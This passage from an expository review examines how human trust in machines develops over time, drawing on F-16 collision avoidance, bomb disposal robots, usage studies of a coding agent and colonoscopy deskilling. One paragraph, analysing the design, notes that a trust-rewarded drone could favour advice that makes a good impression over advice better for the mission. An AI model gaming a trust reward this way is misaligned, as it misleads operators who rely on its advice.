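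Their basic weakness, however, is that a classifier has to learn from examples in which researchers already know how much people trusted the machine, usually from questionnaires, so it inherits any flaws in those questionnaires. Also, a racing heart can mean that the operator distrusts the robot, has just run back to the vehicle or has seen a man with a rifle. Guo and Yang add that the sensors can be intrusive and sensitive to noise. Their model instead combines the robot's record with the ratings that each person gives during training and occasionally afterwards.

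Once a robot can estimate trust, its designers must decide how it should use the estimate. The drone that advised people on searching houses used its estimate to plan its advice. Bhat and colleagues gave it a score that fell when the soldier was hurt or time was lost and rose whenever the drone expected to gain trust, with the largest reward for trust early in the mission. Because the drone gained trust only by giving advice that turned out well, the score did not simply reward pleasing people. But the drone could still favour safe advice that made a good impression over advice that was better for the mission, and the score gave it no reason to lower trust that was too high. A drone designed for calibration would need to compare the operator's estimated trust with its own chance of being right at the next house, and alert the operator when trust was higher.

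## What happens when people work with such machines for months or years?

In the longest experiment described so far, teams spent two seven-hour sessions with a faulty pilot. Many operators work with the same machine for years, and most of the evidence about them comes from interviews, flight tests and usage logs. No experimenter controlled how reliable these machines were, and often the machines improved, the work changed and some people left. This makes it easier to describe how trust changed than to explain why.

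### A fighter jet that avoids the ground by itself

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) is meant to keep pilots from flying working F-16 fighters into the ground. When a crash is imminent, it takes control and rolls the aircraft upright. *Distrust of Automation* (2017), a set of US Air Force slides, traces the system's development to at least 1983 and describes fierce resistance from pilots, although it could save their lives. The slides present a Black Hawk helicopter accident that killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen as another case of reluctance to use automation.

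Pilots seem to have changed their minds about the system soon after the Air Force introduced it in September 2014. In *Automation saves another pilot*, an article from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), Skoog of NASA says that pilot opinion reversed completely within weeks. He had helped test the system and believed in it, and he was reporting his impression, not a measurement.

Researchers then studied pilots' trust more systematically. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports on interviews with F-16 pilots from the first year of a field study. According to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, the researchers also sent out a large survey in April, two months after the press reported the system's first save of an F-16, in Syria.

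If Skoog's timing is right, that rescue probably did not cause the first rise in trust, unless pilots had heard about it long before the press did. The more likely cause is that pilots flew for several weeks without the system interfering.

Later rescues may have strengthened this trust. In May 2016, a pilot from an allied country lost consciousness during a training manoeuvre, and Auto-GCAS rolled his F-16 upright. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reported that the system had saved four pilots by then. These rescues show that the system can work, but to know how often it does, one would also need the number of crashes it should have prevented and did not.

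Most F-16 pilots will never need a rescue, so they can learn little from their own experience about whether the system would save them. A model of trust based on counts of successes and failures would have almost no data. These pilots have to rely on other people's stories, what they know about the design, and how rarely the system bothers them.

Unwanted interventions, or nuisance activations, are therefore especially important. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) reports that test pilots' trust depended on the system avoiding nuisance activations, on its manoeuvres resembling a pilot's own, and on training. Avoiding nuisance activations can conflict with safety. If a jet is diving at 150 metres per second, a system that takes over one second earlier does so 150 metres higher, where it might interrupt a pilot who is flying low on purpose. Waiting the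 extra second annoys fewer pilots but leaves less room for error in the aircraft's estimated height.

The main demand on these pilots was cognitive, because they had to learn when the system would act and what it would do. They also faced a self-regulative demand, because accepting the system meant admitting that they might black out or misjudge a dive. The social demand was probably small, because Auto-GCAS does only one thing, and only when a crash is seconds away, so pilots have little to coordinate with it.

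Tests of an optionally piloted aircraft, which can fly with or without a pilot on board, lasted longer. Wang et al. (2025) reviewed more than 200 hours of flight test data from 2021 to 2023 to describe how trust forms, holds steady or declines. They also discuss changes in trust thresholds, the levels of trust a pilot needs to leave the aircraft in control. For example, a pilot whose trust stays the same might leave the aircraft alone at high altitude but take over near the runway, where a mistake would be harder to correct.

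Calendar time can also exaggerate how much experience people have. Two hundred hours over three years is about 67 hours a year. The operator on the convoy patrol would spend that long with the robot in less than two weeks of eight-hour shifts.

### Bomb disposal teams and their robots

Bomb disposal personnel work more closely with their machines. For *The Quiet Professional*, Carpenter (2013) interviewed 23 people who did this work in the US military and used robots to inspect and disarm explosives. Carpenter calls the robots semiautonomous, but a person controlled them remotely, so the interviews are better evidence about attachment than about trust in a robot's judgement.

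These operators generally did not treat robots as human teammates. Carpenter found distinct patterns in what the operators expected of each other, but these expectations did not apply to the robots. This is understandable because team leaders often ask every member for an expert opinion before deciding what to do, and a remote-controlled robot cannot give one.

Some operators gave their robots human traits. Others saw the robot as part of themselves. In *When robots become friends can emotions cloud decision making*, a press account of the interviews, one man imagines his ideal robot as a human avatar and says "it would be me with remote control". In this view, the robot is neither a tool nor a teammate. Someone who thinks of a robot this way has no separate partner to trust or distrust, but may take its failures personally.

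According to Nature World News (2013), Carpenter also wanted to know whether attachment ever interfered with a mission's outcome. Interviews are a weak way to find out because they can show that an operator was fond of a robot, but not what the operator would have done otherwise. A stronger test would compare how readily operators send a familiar robot and a new one of the same model into the same danger.

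The best-known evidence that attachment to a robot can be dangerous is an anecdote. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) repeats a story from a 2009 book about a soldier in Iraq who ran across a battlefield under machine-gun fire to rescue his robot, and uses it to warn that thinking of a robot as alive can have harmful consequences. A single second-hand story can't show how often this happens, or that the soldier acted out of affection.

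The soldier may have had a practical reason for fetching the robot. Suppose that without it, his team would have to approach five bombs on foot before a replacement arrived, with a 1 per cent chance of a death each time. The total risk would be about 5 per cent, so fetching the robot at a 2 per cent risk would be safer. At a 20 per cent risk, fetching it would be a bad decision, whether he acted out of affection or misjudged the danger.

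Operators' affection for these robots can't have depended on flawless performance. Ososky and colleagues cite a 2005 review in which military and rescue robots ran for only six to 20 hours between failures, so an operator would have met a failure every few shifts, and repairs could take days. This suggests that people can become attached to a machine they know to be unreliable, and that being fond of a robot doesn't necessarily mean trusting it too much.

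Danger also affects whether operators rely on the robot or on themselves. Ososky and colleagues point out that a soldier might always send the robot to a bomb, even when confident of disarming it themselves, because losing a robot is better than losing a soldier. In that case, experience would change how operators use the robot more than whether they use it.

Bomb disposal operators thus have to learn how the robot fails (a cognitive demand), decide whether to treat it as a teammate (a social one), and notice when their fondness for it is affecting a decision (a self-regulative one). The last is hard to do under fire.

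### What experienced users of a coding agent do

Software developers who use coding agents provide much larger samples. These agents are AI systems that read files, edit code and run commands at a person's request. They have no bodies, and their mistakes rarely injure anyone, so the evidence applies only partly to robots. But their users, like robot operators, must decide whether to approve each action or let the machine work and step in when something goes wrong.

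Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people use Claude Code, the company's own coding agent. By default, users must approve every action. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, and people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the work that follows one instruction.

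Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but differently. Users who approve every step rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse an action before it happens, while those who let the agent run have to watch it and stop it when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reads the same figures less favourably and says that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Interruptions nearly doubled, but the increase is only four turns in 100.

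Neither figure measures how well users supervise the agent. If they interrupt nine turns in 100, the quality of their supervision depends on how many of the other 91 contain a mistake that someone should have stopped. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Others had little to do with errors. For example, some users interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone.

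The number of times people interrupt an agent is hard to interpret. Between August and December 2025, Anthropic employees' average number of interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. They may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users outside the company may have interrupted more often because they attempted harder tasks.

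The study also compares users with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may differ from those who stop early. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, and 200 always approve everything automatically while 800 never do. If all 200 keep using it but only 300 of the others do, the share who approve everything automatically rises from 20 to 40 per cent without anyone changing their behaviour. The gradual rise that Anthropic describes as a sign of accumulating trust could therefore partly reflect which users stayed.

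The agent takes on some of the supervision by stopping to ask questions. It did this more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions help users decide when to pay attention. But an agent can ask only about problems it detects, so a user who waits for questions will miss the mistakes it doesn't notice.

A second study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions and separates knowledge of the work from experience with the machine. It defines an expert as someone who understands the task, such as an accountant who knows which rules a program must apply, even if they have never written code.

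| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's actions per instruction | about 5 | about 12 |
| Words of output per instruction | about 600 | about 3,200 |
| Troubled sessions that ended in verified success | 4% | 15% |

Novices also gave up more often. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 19 per cent of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7 per cent of everyone else's. People who understand the work can apparently hand over more of it and still recover when the agent makes mistakes.

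This result may come partly from how Anthropic measured expertise. A language model rated each user's expertise from the conversation, based partly on whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user. Models also judged success partly from the same conversation, so a session that went well for other reasons could make its user look more expert. The sessions came from about 235,000 people, with fewer than two sessions per person on average, so this study can't show how individuals change either.

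Users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do and only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Dividing decisions this way resembles coordinating with a partner, which is the social demand, although a user can do so and still regard the agent as a tool. The shift from approving actions to monitoring them increases the self-regulative demand, because users have to choose when to look closely.

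### When the operator's own skill declines

Operators need skill to judge when to look closely, and that skill may fade if the machine does most of the work. The most prominent recent evidence comes from a study of colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The system was then on for some days and off for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

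| | Examinations | Adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. The fall remained significant after the researchers accounted for patients' age and sex and for differences between doctors. But the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

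Loss of skill is only one possible explanation, because the clinics also became much busier. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 over periods of similar length. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, or the doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no record of how long doctors spent looking, so they could not check whether the doctors had sped up.

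Something besides the doctors' skill may also have changed. In 20 earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight points on average, so if only skill had changed, AI should have made up for much of the loss. But detection with AI was still lower than it had been before AI was introduced, though the difference was not statistically significant. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have looked less carefully whether the system was on or off.

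Less careful looking may be a better explanation than lost ability. These doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so it would be surprising if they forgot how to recognise an adenoma in three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI. If so, reminders might restore their attention quickly, whereas lost ability would need retraining.

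Working with AI might also improve people's skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial about a study by Okumura and colleagues, describes a reassuring sign from colonoscopy with computer-aided detection. A system that marks an adenoma the doctor has just overlooked gives immediate feedback on what to look for. Doctors might learn more if they searched first and treated the mark as a correction than if they waited for it.

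If skill or attention does decline, people may not notice. In 40 examinations, a fall in detection from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent means finding adenomas in about nine patients instead of 11, a difference that chance often produces. Bender et al. (2025) interviewed four flight instructors and seven student pilots about automation. The instructors emphasised flying by hand because they understood the risk of over-reliance. The students relied on automation but felt ready to fly without it, which could not be confirmed from interviews alone.

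An unnoticed decline makes it harder to know when to overrule a machine. In the earlier example, an operator who followed the robot only when unsure was right in 85 per cent of cases. Suppose that operator still feels sure in the same half of the cases but is now right in only 75 per cent of them, down from 90:

0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.775

The operator is still using the same rule with the same confidence, but their corrections now bring the result below the 80 per cent they would get by always following the robot.

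The robot will also seem to improve as the operator's skill at finding mistakes fades. Suppose it makes ten mistakes in 100 reports. If the operator notices eight of them, the robot appears to be right 92 per cent of the time. If they later notice only four, it appears to be right 96 per cent of the time. Their trust grows and they check less, which gives them even less practice at finding mistakes.

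Skill loss is most serious when operators rarely intervene. In *Team cognition in remote maritime operations*, Josten (2026) reviews 51 publications relevant to controlling ships remotely and warns that complacency can erode skills over time. Operators may then struggle to regain manual control when they unexpectedly have to. A remote operator who takes over twice a year must handle the most difficult situations after months with little practice.

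### Do the demands shift with experience?

New operators may struggle mainly to understand a machine, while experienced ones may think more about managing the partnership and their own checking. The coding agent's users fit this pattern best, since those with more experience approved fewer individual actions and interrupted more often. The doctors' possible decline also suggests that long experience can create a problem with self-regulation that beginners do not have.

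Other evidence suggests that the cognitive demand doesn't go away. The railway signallers had at least five years' experience with their route-setting system and still differed in how well they felt they understood it. Software updates can also change how a familiar machine behaves, so an operator whose robot is updated every three months may spend much of each year relearning it.

A "shift" towards coordination and self-review can also mean either that these demands have grown or that another has shrunk. Suppose a new operator spends six hours a week working out what the robot is doing, two coordinating with it, and two reviewing their own decisions. A year later, each takes two hours. Coordination and self-review have risen from 40 to 67 per cent of the total, but only because the operator has learned how the robot works. Neither has become harder or takes more time. If operators report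 only which demand is greatest, a questionnaire cannot distinguish this from a real increase in the other two.

To find out whether the demands change, researchers would have to follow the same people from their first day and measure each demand separately:

| Demand | What to measure every few months | Evidence of a shift |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Operators' predictions of what the machine will do in set situations | Wrong predictions become rare and stay rare after updates |
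| Social | Time spent coordinating, and misunderstandings about who does what | Coordination takes more time or causes more of the remaining problems |
| Self-regulative | Operators' accuracy without the machine, and their own estimate of it | The gap between the two persists or grows |

Operators' predictions are better evidence of understanding than their own ratings of it, because their standards change. After a year, an operator may know enough about a robot to realise how much they don't understand, and rate their understanding lower than they did in the first week. To measure the social demand, researchers could also log how often operators formally agree who will check what. If the theory of relationship equity is right, these agreements should become rarer.

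The researchers would also need to separate the operator's experience from changes in the machine. They could introduce operators to the machine at different times, so that people with a year's experience and people with a month's use the same version. Each operator's history with the machine matters too. Ososky and colleagues describe an experiment in which people whose aid had fallen from 100 to 80 per cent reliability rated it lower than did people whose aid had been 80 per cent reliable all along.

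Operators who leave have to remain part of the analysis. If a study starts with 100 operators and 10 per cent of those remaining leave each month, about 28 will be left after a year. They may have stayed because they liked the robot or because they had no other job to go to. Researchers should at least compare the early scores of those who left with those of the operators who stayed.

Testing operators without the machine is difficult where lives are at risk, though recorded scenes could replace part of a real patrol. Hospitals can do more, because they already examine patients with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor would work with AI for one period and without it for another, in random order. This would help separate the effect of AI from that of a busier clinic. However, doctors who start with AI may still be affected by a loss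 of skill during their period without it. The trial would need to measure their unaided performance repeatedly after the AI is switched off, which would also show whether they recover in days or months.
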